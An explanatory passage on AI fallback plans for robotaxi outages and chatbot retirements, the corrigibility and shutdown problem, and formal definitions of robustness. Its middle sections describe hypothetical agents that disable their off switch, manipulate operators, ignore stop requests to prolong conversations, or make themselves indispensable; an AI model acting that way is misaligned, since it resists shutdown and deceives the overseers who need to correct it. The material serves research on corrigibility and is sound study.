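Notice should be long enough for people to act on it. Two weeks is enough to copy a set of prompts but may be too short to find a therapist. In a blackout, an operator can't give two weeks' notice, but it can warn the city within minutes of a surge in requests. Waymo's chief executive apologised to the mayor because her staff had not told him that they had cleared the cars he reported before 7 pm.

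A substitute has to be available and have spare capacity when people need it. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the government should ensure backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The backup would need its own communications and power, or the same blackout could disable it too. Chatbot users should be able to try the successor while the old model is still running, so that they find out what the new one lacks before they lose the old one. Most users could not do this when OpenAI switched models in August.

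The plan must also specify who takes over and how everyone will know that the handover has happened. In San Francisco, firefighters and other emergency workers moved some of the stalled cars. The city documented at least four such incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city and Waymo have since agreed that operators rely too much on these workers. A robotaxi company could instead keep its own recovery crews near the busiest districts and promise to reach a blocked fire route within a stated time. Where no one can take over, as perhaps in Wuhan, the car has to move itself out of the way.

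People who have to cope when an AI system stops need data. San Francisco wants the number, duration and location of robotaxi stoppages so it can see, for example, whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations. Waymo first claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, then voluntarily released some of them. Chatbot users need a copy of their conversations and settings in a form that another service can read. The conversations may contain a person's most intimate thoughts, so the company also has to say how long it will keep its own copy.

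Stopping units in the right order can prevent much of the trouble. In the invented fleet, sending 400 of the 800 cars home would not end the queue, since 400 − 300 = 100 cars would still be stalled. The recalled cars would also cross dark junctions on the way to the depot and send more requests for help. A better plan would be to park the empty cars at the nearest safe kerb, let the occupied ones finish their trips, and bring the fleet home in waves. Assistants would first help the cars blocking an ambulance or another robotaxi. Similarly, a company retiring a chatbot could first stop accepting new users, so that fewer people come to depend on it while existing users move to something else.

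## Whether an AI system accepts a request to stop

The plans for parking robotaxis and retiring chatbots assume that a system stops when somebody with authority tells it to. This is reasonable for a machine that follows fixed rules and has a working switch. It is less secure for an **agent**, here meaning a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, because an agent usually can't reach its goal if it is switched off.

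Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup of coffee, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it can disable the switch for a one-point penalty, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. A robot that maximises expected points will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. The essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* makes the same argument for almost any goal, since shutdown greatly reduces the chance of achieving it.

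The designer could deduct points for touching the switch, but as with the vase in the delivery robot's path, a penalty covers only the kinds of interference that somebody anticipated.

### Four conditions for accepting correction

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues proposed that AI agents should be **corrigible**, meaning that they accept correction from outside. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their four conditions, which are roughly as follows:

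- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers when one breaks.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A working stop button satisfies only some of these conditions. An agent that shuts down on request after passing its task to another program with no off switch meets the first condition but fails the fourth. An agent that persuades its programmers that nothing is wrong may never be asked to stop. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no existing algorithm gave a system the incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

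### Compensating the agent for being stopped

The simplest design is a built-in rule that the system shuts down on command, whatever it calculates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this rule in a small game where the system may contain a programming error. One action gains the user 2 points in half of all cases and loses 50 in the other half. A second action always gains 1 point. The user knows which case applies and can advise the system. But in one system out of ten, a sign error makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54, so the system takes the first action whatever the user advises.

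A faulty system meets a bad case 5% of the time, so the user loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points on average from these cases. That is more than the user can win in all the other cases together. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help if the system decides whether to use it, because the same error makes it rate continuing above shutting down. With a built-in rule, the user can ask for the second action and shut down any system that does something else, averaging 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. But if the system can cause the 50-point loss without passing the point where the rule applies, a faulty one will do so, and the user again loses on average.

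The designer could also reward the system for shutting down. If the reward is too large, the system shuts itself down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless. **Utility indifference**, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward equal to what the system would have expected to receive by continuing. The coffee robot would receive 10 points for a delivery and 10 if somebody switched it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 points and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

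A small gain can upset the balance. If the robot can disable the switch without losing any points and gain a tenth of a point by using the parts for something else, disabling it is worth 10.1 points, and the robot does it. Carey also considers a version that keeps the system exactly indifferent whatever it does about the switch, but then the system's calculations often don't determine what it does. If a human settles every tie, the human makes all the decisions that affect shutdown, and there is little point in having an autonomous system.

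Carey and Everitt also point out that, before any request arrives, a system with utility indifference plans as if none will ever come. It therefore has no reason to maintain a mechanism needed only for shutting down, or to make sure that the programs it creates can also be stopped. Jessica Taylor's variant, causal indifference, makes the system plan for worlds both with and without a request, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. This gives it a reason to stay ready to stop, but no reason to keep the operator properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, both designs manipulate the operator for a small extra reward and then obey whatever the operator says. The manipulated operator sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, and the average result is worse than shutting down.

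### Uncertainty about what people want

A different design gives the system the single goal of satisfying a person's preferences but leaves it unsure what those preferences are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in the **off-switch game** (2017), where a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off.

The robot can have an incentive to let the person decide whether to switch it off, because her decision contains information that it lacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it only if it is bad, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4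 × 0 = 6.

The robot has less incentive to defer if the person makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot defers only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 5%.

A robot can reasonably overrule a person who is often wrong if its confidence is justified, but Carey objects that it may not be. The theorems supporting this design assume that the system has the right beliefs about the person's possible preferences, and the game with the sign error violates that assumption. The faulty system is also uncertain about the user's preferences, but every possibility it considers favours the harmful action, so no instruction can change what it does. For the design to work reliably, the system would have to be uncertain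 about everything that might matter, and Carey considers exact reasoning on that scale intractable. A shutdown button is meant for when the other safeguards have failed, including the system's model of what people want.

Carey and Everitt add an example in which a user wants one of three things. A system that asks her which one she wants and obeys achieves an expected utility of 2/3. A system that expects to know how manipulation distorts her answer may manipulate her and decode the answer, because it expects slightly higher utility that way. If it is wrong about the distortion, the utility is −2/3, which is worse than the zero from shutting down.

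### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem explains why these designs have so little room. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The theorem is about the agent's preferences, in the sense of what it would choose. It has six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
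- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- It plans by backward induction, which means that it predicts its later choices and uses them to decide what to do now.
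- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers some prospect it expects with the button unpressed to some prospect it expects with the button pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

For example, suppose continuing is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 4. If there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button, the expected value of leaving the button alone is 7. Reducing that chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, and increasing it to 90% lowers the expected value to 4.6. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press. A smaller gap between 10 and 4 would reduce the incentive but not remove it.

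The theorem would not apply to an agent that was exactly indifferent between the two prospects, but any small improvement to one of them would make the agent prefer it. Thornley instead proposes leaving a gap in the agent's preferences, making them what philosophers call **incomplete**. For example, someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the law firm offers another £10 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would have made them prefer law.

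Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In a ten-minute run, such an agent would rather collect five coins than three, but it has no preference between any ten-minute run and any hour-long one. Under the theorem, it then has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown that only changes how long it runs.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small gridworlds. They measured **neutrality** with the formula

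−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length of run. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1. They also measured **usefulness** by dividing the coins an agent collects in a run by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and averaging the result. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

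However, this measure of usefulness ignores how much the agent loses by choosing a short run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects ten. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 5.5 on average, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects as many coins as it can in whichever run it chooses. The design also does not meet all four conditions for corrigibility, since having no preference about the length of a run does not by itself give the agent a reason to be honest or to repair a broken button.

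### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define what a system's behaviour must achieve, regardless of how the system works. In their model, H = 0 means that a person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and any other systems it created have shut down. U is the person's utility, with zero as a neutral level, and U₀ is the utility the person would have if the system shut down. A system has **shutdown instructability** if it meets three conditions.

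**Obedience** requires that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means we impose the request from outside, so the system has to shut down even in situations where this person would never have asked. A weaker version covers only requests that people actually make.

**Vigilance** is a condition on the person, which the system must ensure. Let x be everything the person knows when deciding. The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever

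E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x],

that is, whenever they can expect a worse result from how the system will behave than from shutting it down. They may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. A system can undermine vigilance by lying or by hiding its plans.

**Caution** requires that

E[U₀] ≥ 0,

so that shutting the system down causes no expected loss.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. Carey and Everitt's proof, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

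1. Suppose the person could have some information x for which E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x].
2. By vigilance, they would then request shutdown, and by obedience the system would shut down.
3. The actual outcome would then be the shutdown outcome, so E[U | x] would equal E[U₀ | x], which contradicts the first step.
4. Therefore E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x] for every x the person could have. Averaging over x gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and by caution E[U₀] ≥ 0. ∎

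The system is guaranteed only to do no harm on average, relative to the neutral level. A system that always shuts down at once satisfies all three conditions if shutting down does no harm, so doing the job has to be a separate requirement.

### A chatbot that wants to continue

Carey and Everitt's main example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, while ending it is worth 0 to everyone. Users ask to stop exactly when stopping is better for them, unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case each asks for the opposite.

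The chatbot can manipulate or not, and it can then obey, ignore or invert the request. Four combinations show what each condition does.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Users better off stopping | Users better off continuing | Average utility | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | Stop (0) | Continue (1) | 0.5 | None |
| Manipulates, obeys | Continue (−1) | Stop (0) | −0.5 | Vigilance |
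| Doesn't manipulate, ignores requests | Continue (−1) | Continue (1) | 0 | Obedience |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of each request | Stop (0) | Continue (1) | 0.5 | Obedience |

A chatbot that maximises conversation time will ignore requests to stop, because ignoring them keeps every user in the conversation. The chatbot in the second row obeys every request and still leaves its users worse off on average, so a test that checked only whether it stops when told to would miss this harm. All four chatbots are cautious, since ending the conversation never does any harm.

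The chatbot in the last row does as well as the one in the first, because it works out what each user needs and gives them that instead of what they asked for. Carey and Everitt call this **shutdown alignment**, meaning that the system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees a non-negative average. The system needs less supervision, which helps when nobody is available to watch it.

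Its weakness is that the user is no longer in control. If users come to care only about being obeyed, the average utility of the last chatbot falls to −1, while shutting down would still be worth 0. By contrast, Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system with a vigilant user never does worse than shutting down when the user's values and requests change, provided the user stays vigilant. They also prove that only obedient systems that ensure vigilance have this property.

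### An agent nobody can afford to stop

Obedience and vigilance leave one loophole, because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a firm's accounting agent takes over the payroll and lets the written procedures go out of date, until nobody else can pay the staff. Keeping the agent now leaves the firm 2 units worse off than before it had the agent, but shutting it down would leave the staff unpaid and the firm 10 units worse off.

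The manager knows all this and does not request a shutdown, since −2 is better than −10. She is vigilant, and the agent would obey her if she asked, but the expected utility is still −2. The agent is not cautious, because E[U₀] = −10. To be cautious, it would have to keep the procedures up to date, so that the firm could return to its old position at no loss. The manager would then compare −2 with 0 and shut the agent down.

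Caution is measured as an average, so an agent can be cautious even if shutting it down occasionally causes a disaster. If shutdown lowers utility by 100 on one day in a hundred and raises it by 2 on every other day, the average is a gain of 0.98, and the agent still counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to such risks, but this requires someone to build that aversion into the function.

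The condition also depends on what counts as shutting down. Suddenly cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network, or to a ventilator, may be dangerous. Carey and Everitt suggest that an ideal shutdown should end the agent's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. On that reading, a system that people depend on could be cautious if its shutdown included an orderly handover.

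Building such a system is the harder problem. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, anyone who had that function could tell the system to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown request. They hope that approximations can be found. Having AI advisers debate a plan might help the person judge it, and penalties for side effects might limit the harm a shutdown causes. These methods may make vigilance more likely, but the definition requires it to be certain.

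The definition also permits some manipulation that Soares and colleagues' second condition for corrigibility forbids. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the good outweighs the bad, a vigilant person has no reason to stop the agent, so it can still meet the definition. But the definition is easier to test than their condition, because it concerns what a system does and what follows rather than what the system attempts.

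### Is the problem as hard as it looks?

Thorstad is most concerned with cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, unless it is shut down. He argues that the usual arguments do not show that it is hard to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown in these cases.

He points out that even if staying on would help with one of an agent's goals, the agent may have other goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting what people want. Suppose the coffee robot loses 5 points for defying its owner. Disabling the switch is then worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 points, and leaving it alone is worth 8. Predicting that the robot will resist therefore requires assumptions about all its goals and their weights. The assumptions have to be even stronger in a catastrophe, because it would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. Experiments on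 current models don't settle the question either, because how often a model resists shutdown can depend heavily on the wording of the request.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue running until a person asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be bad, so it can change the agent's expectations. It can also matter in itself to an agent that cares about human preferences, because ignoring a button is different from tampering with it after someone has asked for a shutdown. Such an agent violates Thornley's last assumption.

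Thorstad also rejects an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. In a new situation, many of these reward functions may favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown. If the ratio were nine to one, the chance of shutdown would be one in ten. Thorstad replies that models do not learn this way. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake.

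This seems right about the extreme assumption, but the agent that learned to follow the wrong bot had also performed well in training, so models that generalise may not do so as intended. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to train them not to interfere with a shutdown button. Thorstad answers that his dog doesn't always obey him but will not eat him, and that imperfect obedience is likewise very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

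Carey's sign error is a better reply. A request to stop changes an agent's expectations only if the agent treats it as evidence, and an agent with a bad enough model of human preferences may not. Thorstad could say that such a severe error is unlikely in an agent that understands people well, but a shutdown request is most needed when something unlikely has gone wrong. His argument also covers only existential catastrophes. An agent that ignored a request to stop and emptied one person's bank account would be unsafe by TAILOR's definition. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs evidence that it will stop, regardless of how strong the arguments are that it won't.

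Thorstad's other objection is that some solutions make agents perform worse, which he calls a safety tax. His example is the neutral agent, which is as willing to take a short run with few coins as a long run with many. He correctly notes that the number of coins it forgoes has no upper limit, but with two equally likely run lengths it never forgoes more than half of what an ordinary agent collects. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and accept that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness.

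How much usefulness an agent loses by being neutral about how long it runs depends on its job. An agent that books train tickets rarely needs to influence how long it runs, so it would lose little. A delivery robot has to recharge itself, and if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot might stop in the street as readily as return to its charger.

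## What robustness means

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a **target** under specified changes to a **modifier**. For example, an agent that shuts down when its developers type "stop" in the laboratory may carry on when a stranger words the request differently. Here the target is shutting down and the modifier is the wording of the request.

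The definition has two more parts. The **domain** is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the **tolerance** is how much the target may change and still count as stable. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every setting m in the domain,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures how far the target has moved and α is the tolerance. As in Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience, "do" means that somebody sets the value from outside. Nobody has to carry out every change, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

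A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete without a domain. Freiesleben and Grote point to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every model does badly on some data, so no model is robust to everything. The right domain and tolerance depend on the use. Software that supports clinical decisions needs a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

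### Noise, a new hospital and a reworded question

The same scheme fits quite different cases. The entries in this table are invented.

| | Noise in an image | A new hospital | A reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The label for one head scan | The share of bleeds that the software finds | The dose that a chatbot names |
| Modifier | The brightness of each pixel | The hospital that supplies the scans | The wording of the question |
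| Domain | Changes of up to 1% per pixel | Any hospital in the country | Rewordings that a pharmacist considers equivalent |
| Tolerance | None | A fall of 2 percentage points | None in the dose, any amount in the phrasing |

Noise is the easiest case to specify, because a computer can measure how far apart two images are. A move to a new hospital is harder to specify, because the machines, the patients and the habits of the staff all change at once. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that matched certified eye doctors at grading diabetic eye disease during training. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many photographs because staff had taken them in poor light.

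The domain is hard to define when a question is reworded. "Can I take this with milk?" and "Can I take this without milk?" differ by three letters but may need opposite answers, while two questions that share almost no words can mean the same thing. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, suggests treating prompts as similar if they are synonymous, which is sensible, but someone still has to judge which prompts are synonymous.

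Stability is not always desirable. The chatbot should name a different dose if the patient is a child. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Researchers found that these maps stay much the same when the model changes, which is a bad sign because the maps are meant to explain that model.

In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed hundreds of papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". Under the general definition they report, a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to errors in its parameters, the numbers set during training. That definition leaves out snow on a road sign, which changes the input rather than the parameters. They also distinguish robustness to attacks from robustness to natural changes such as poor light. In Freiesleben and Grote's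 scheme, these kinds of robustness have different modifiers and domains, so much of the disagreement is about which modifiers and domains to specify.

### Worst cases and a safe distance

Engineers usually express robustness as a worst case. Let ℓ(f, x, y) be the **loss**, a number for how bad the output of model f is on input x when the right answer is y. For noise, the quantity of interest is

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f, x + δ, y),

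where Δ contains all the perturbations in the domain. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, trace this approach to robust optimisation, in which a planner chooses the option with the lowest cost when the unknown quantities turn out as badly as possible. Training a model this way means minimising the sum of these worst-case losses over the training examples.

For a new hospital, the worst case is over a set 𝒫 of distributions, one for each hospital that might use the software:

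max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(f, x, y)].

Robustness still depends on the average within each hospital, but good results in one hospital can't offset bad results in another. Suppose the software misses 4% of bleeds in 19 hospitals and 30% in a twentieth. The average miss rate across hospitals is 5.3%, but the worst case is 30%. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its likelihood. A system is not robust if it performs badly in even one scenario in the domain, however unlikely.

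Their own definition measures change from a starting point, whereas a worst-case loss is an absolute figure. Software that misses 40% of bleeds in every hospital is stable by their definition, because its performance doesn't change, but it is still useless. A regulator concerned with safety would also want to know the worst-case loss.

The third formal version measures robustness by distance. The **radius** of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. A **certified radius** is a distance within which somebody has proved that the label cannot change, so it is never larger than the true radius. The true radius is hard to compute for most large models, but for a linear classifier it takes only a one-line calculation.

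Suppose a classifier takes two measurements from a scan, x = (x₁, x₂), and reports a bleed if the score w · x + b is positive, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. For x = (2, 1), the score is

3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5.

A change δ alters the score by w · δ. The most damaging change of a given length points directly against w, and lowers the score by that length times ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score therefore reaches zero after a distance of

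5 / 5 = 1.

The nearest point on the boundary is (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. No change shorter than 1 can alter the label.

The radius depends on how one measures distance. Tocchetti and colleagues list three common measures. The calculation above uses straight-line distance. If the measure is instead the largest change to any single coordinate, the radius is 5 / (3 + 4), or about 0.71, because both coordinates can fall together. If the measure is the number of coordinates that change, changing one is enough, since lowering x₁ from 2 to below 1/3 makes the score negative. Hornischer notes that researchers have not settled which measure is right for images.

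A worst-case measure can also be too strict. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, allow robustness to be measured either by a guarantee that no change within a range alters the label or by the probability that a random change leaves it the same. If a point is drawn uniformly from the disc of radius 1.2 around (2, 1), it keeps the same label about 96% of the time. The guarantee fails because the remaining points are across the boundary. The probability is the better measure for accidental changes, such as dust on a lens, while the guarantee is better if someone may choose the change deliberately.

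### Accuracy, reliability and resilience

Tibo and colleagues postulate that a constant classifier is maximally robust, because robustness and accuracy are separate properties. For example, software that reports "no bleed" for every scan never changes its label, whatever the noise or the hospital. Under this postulate it is maximally robust, even though it misses every bleed.

Robustness helps accuracy only in combination with other facts. Suppose software labels 96% of ordinary scans correctly, and adding noise changes the right answer in 1% of cases and the software's label in 5%. Tibo and colleagues prove that its accuracy on noisy scans is then at least 96 − 1 − 5 = 90%. The 1% matters because heavy noise can hide a bleed, and a label that stays the same may then no longer be justified.

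In *Robustness*, a separate entry in TAILOR's handbook, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and two colleagues distinguish robustness from reliability. They use reliability for wear, obsolescence and failures in normal operation, and robustness for abnormal conditions such as user mistakes and attacks. A scan reader that works with every make of scanner but crashes one night in ten is robust to changes of scanner but unreliable.

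Resilience is the ability to recover. If the software's detection rate falls from 96% to 70% when a new scanner arrives, and returns to 96% the next day after a technician recalibrates it, the software is resilient but was not robust to the change. Some sources don't separate the two terms this way. The *Robustness* entry counts both prevention and recovery as ways to ensure robustness, and its example of recovery is a customer-service chatbot that passes a question to a person when it is unsure. The AI Act also explains robustness in terms of resilience. The distinction is useful when errors made before the recovery matter, since recalibrating the software does not help a patient whose bleed it missed the day before.

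### Generalisation

A model generalises if what it learned from its training examples also holds for new ones. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a different concept from generalisation, while Xu and Mannor prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Both can be right because they use the words differently.

Xu and Mannor first define a stronger property. An algorithm is robust in their sense if one can divide all possible examples into K groups, fixed in advance, so that any new example has nearly the same loss as a training example in its group. If the losses differ by at most ε and no loss exceeds M, then with probability 1 − δ the expected loss and the training loss differ by at most

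ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 groups, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, the second term is about 0.04.

Weak robustness drops the groups and compares averages. It uses, for each n, a collection of possible test sets that contains the actual test set with a probability approaching 1 as n grows. The algorithm is weakly robust if these collections can be chosen so that, in the limit, even the worst test set in the collection has an average loss no higher than the training loss. Weak robustness implies generalisation because the test set nearly always belongs to the collection, and the few exceptions add almost nothing to the expected loss, so the expected loss cannot stay above the training loss. Conversely, if no such choice exists, the test loss keeps exceeding the training loss by a fixed amount with a fixed probability. Since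 the average over a large test set is close to the expected loss, the algorithm does not generalise.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target of this theorem is the average loss, and the modifier is the draw of a new test set from the same source as the training data. The domain leaves out improbable test sets. The theorem therefore equates generalisation with one mild kind of robustness. A model trained to read adults' scans can be fully robust in this sense as long as the new patients are also adults. Xu and Mannor assume that the source does not change, and only conjecture that a similar bound holds when the new data come from a slightly different source. Freiesleben and Grote focus mostly on what happens when the source changes, and they also apply the concept of robustness to single predictions and explanations.

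"Generalise" also has two meanings here. For Xu and Mannor, it means that the expected loss is no higher than the training loss in the limit, so software that is wrong half the time on both training and new data generalises. For Freiesleben and Grote, it means a low error on new data. They call this a necessary condition for robustness, which is a stronger claim than their own definition supports. A model that is equally bad everywhere stays within any tolerance, as Tibo and colleagues' constant classifier does. Freiesleben and Grote argue more convincingly that there is little reason to test the robustness of a model that doesn't work.

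### Safety first, function second

TAILOR's definition of robustness covers safety and, "conditionally to it", function. Suppose a delivery robot keeps to its timetable in snow and darkness because it never slows down for pedestrians. It is not robust under this definition, since it is unsafe. A robot that stops at the kerb when the first drop of rain falls is safe, but it isn't robust either, because it could have continued safely at walking pace. The handbook's shorter definition, which leaves out safety, might count the first robot as robust.

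It is less clear how strictly safety should come first. Suppose a car in fog has three options. The figures for the chance of injury and the value of the trip are invented.

| Option | Chance of injury | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at 50 km/h | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Drive at 20 km/h | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 |
| Park on the shoulder | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 |

If safety has strict priority, the car minimises the chance of injury and considers the trip only to break a tie, so it parks. Because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, function would almost never affect the decision, and the car would stay parked even on a dry day.

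A trade-off rule scores each option as the value of the trip minus the chance of injury multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 1,000, the car drives at 50 km/h. With λ between about 2,020 and 1.6 million, it drives at 20 km/h, and above that it parks. This rule takes function into account, but someone has to decide how much weight an injury gets, and a valuable enough trip can justify any risk.

TAILOR's order is most workable when read as a limit. The car rules out every option above a tolerable risk, say 1 in 100,000, and chooses the most useful of the rest, which is to drive at 20 km/h. The European Commission's expert group on AI took a position between a limit and a trade-off. The group requires systems to behave as intended "while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm," in a passage that PANELFIT, a European project on data protection and research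 ethics, reproduces in its guidelines. Under this requirement, a system must always prevent unacceptable harm and reduce smaller harms while it does its job.

A limit on harm gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, as can happen with a failing ventilator that has no safe off state. The least dangerous option should then take priority, whatever its effect on function. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the tolerance for harm is fixed in advance, while the tolerance for lost function grows as conditions get worse. Their definition needs a small adjustment here because it limits change in either direction, and improvements in safety, such as a car becoming safer in fog, should be allowed.

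### Hornischer's result

A radius describes one input, but a developer would prefer a guarantee for all inputs, for example that whenever the software reports a bleed, no change smaller than some fixed ε alters the label. Hornischer shows that such a guarantee is rarely possible. If ε = 0.5 for the linear classifier, one can move from (2, 1) to (0, 0) in five equal steps, each about 0.45 long and so less than ε.

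| Point | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

If the guarantee held, the label "bleed" at (2, 1) would carry over from each point to the next until it reached (0, 0). But the score there is −5. The guarantee fails at (1.2, 0.6), where the radius is only 0.2. A smaller ε would make the chain of points longer without removing the contradiction.

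The argument works for any classifier if one can turn any realistic input into any other through small steps that are all realistic. A behaviour can then be robust everywhere only if the model shows it on every input or on none. The argument does not apply if the classes are more than ε apart with nothing realistic in between. Handwritten digits are not separated like this, since a 1 can gradually become a 7.

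Hornischer's main theorem needs no measure of distance. It leaves open what "robustly" means and which of a model's behaviours are trustworthy, and it has four premises:

- **Factivity:** if a model robustly shows a behaviour, it shows that behaviour.
- **Robustness:** if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on some input, it does so robustly.
- **Countermodels:** if a model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input, perhaps a different one, on which it robustly fails to show it. For the behaviour "labels the image a 7", a clearly written 2 would do.
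- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the property of being hard to trick into it. A model has this property on an input if it either shows the behaviour or robustly does not.

The premises and some basic logic imply that trustworthy behaviour is trivial. If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on one input similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs, so the behaviour has no boundary. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, a 1963 argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. The proof for the label 7 runs as follows.

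1. Suppose there is a boundary, so that on some image the model does not answer 7 but on a similar image it does. The model is then easy to trick on the first image.
2. By Moore-closure, being hard to trick is itself trustworthy. The model lacks this property on one image, so by Countermodels there is an image on which it robustly lacks it.
3. To lack the property is to not answer 7, and to do so without being robust about it. If both parts hold robustly together, each holds robustly alone.
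4. From the first part, the model robustly does not answer 7 on this image. From the second part and Factivity, it does not robustly do so. This is a contradiction.
5. So wherever the model does not answer 7, it does not answer 7 on any similar image. By the Robustness premise, wherever it does answer 7, it also does so on every similar image. There is no boundary. ∎

We must either reject at least one premise or accept triviality. Hornischer examines three ways to make "robustly" precise. If one fixed ε applies to all inputs, every premise holds and the result is trivial, so he considers this notion too strong.

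If each input instead has its own radius, however small, the Countermodels premise fails and robust behaviour can have a boundary, but this notion of robustness is too weak. A model is then easy to trick only exactly on the boundary, and every point there has neighbours that are not on it. Typical neural networks have continuous scores, so they meet this definition automatically, including one that a sticker can fool. In the linear example, a point with a score of 0.0005 counts as robust with a radius of 0.0001.

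Hornischer's third notion requires a behaviour to hold with high probability, say above 70%, on inputs drawn from around the given one. Factivity fails here, but a weaker version is plausible and enough for the proof, so giving up full Factivity does not avoid the proof's conclusion. He again drops Countermodels and considers this notion a promising compromise, but his worked example has only two possible states. With the linear classifier and noise that is equally likely in every direction, a point just inside the boundary has barely more than half of its neighbours on the same side, so any threshold above one half still fails close enough to the boundary.

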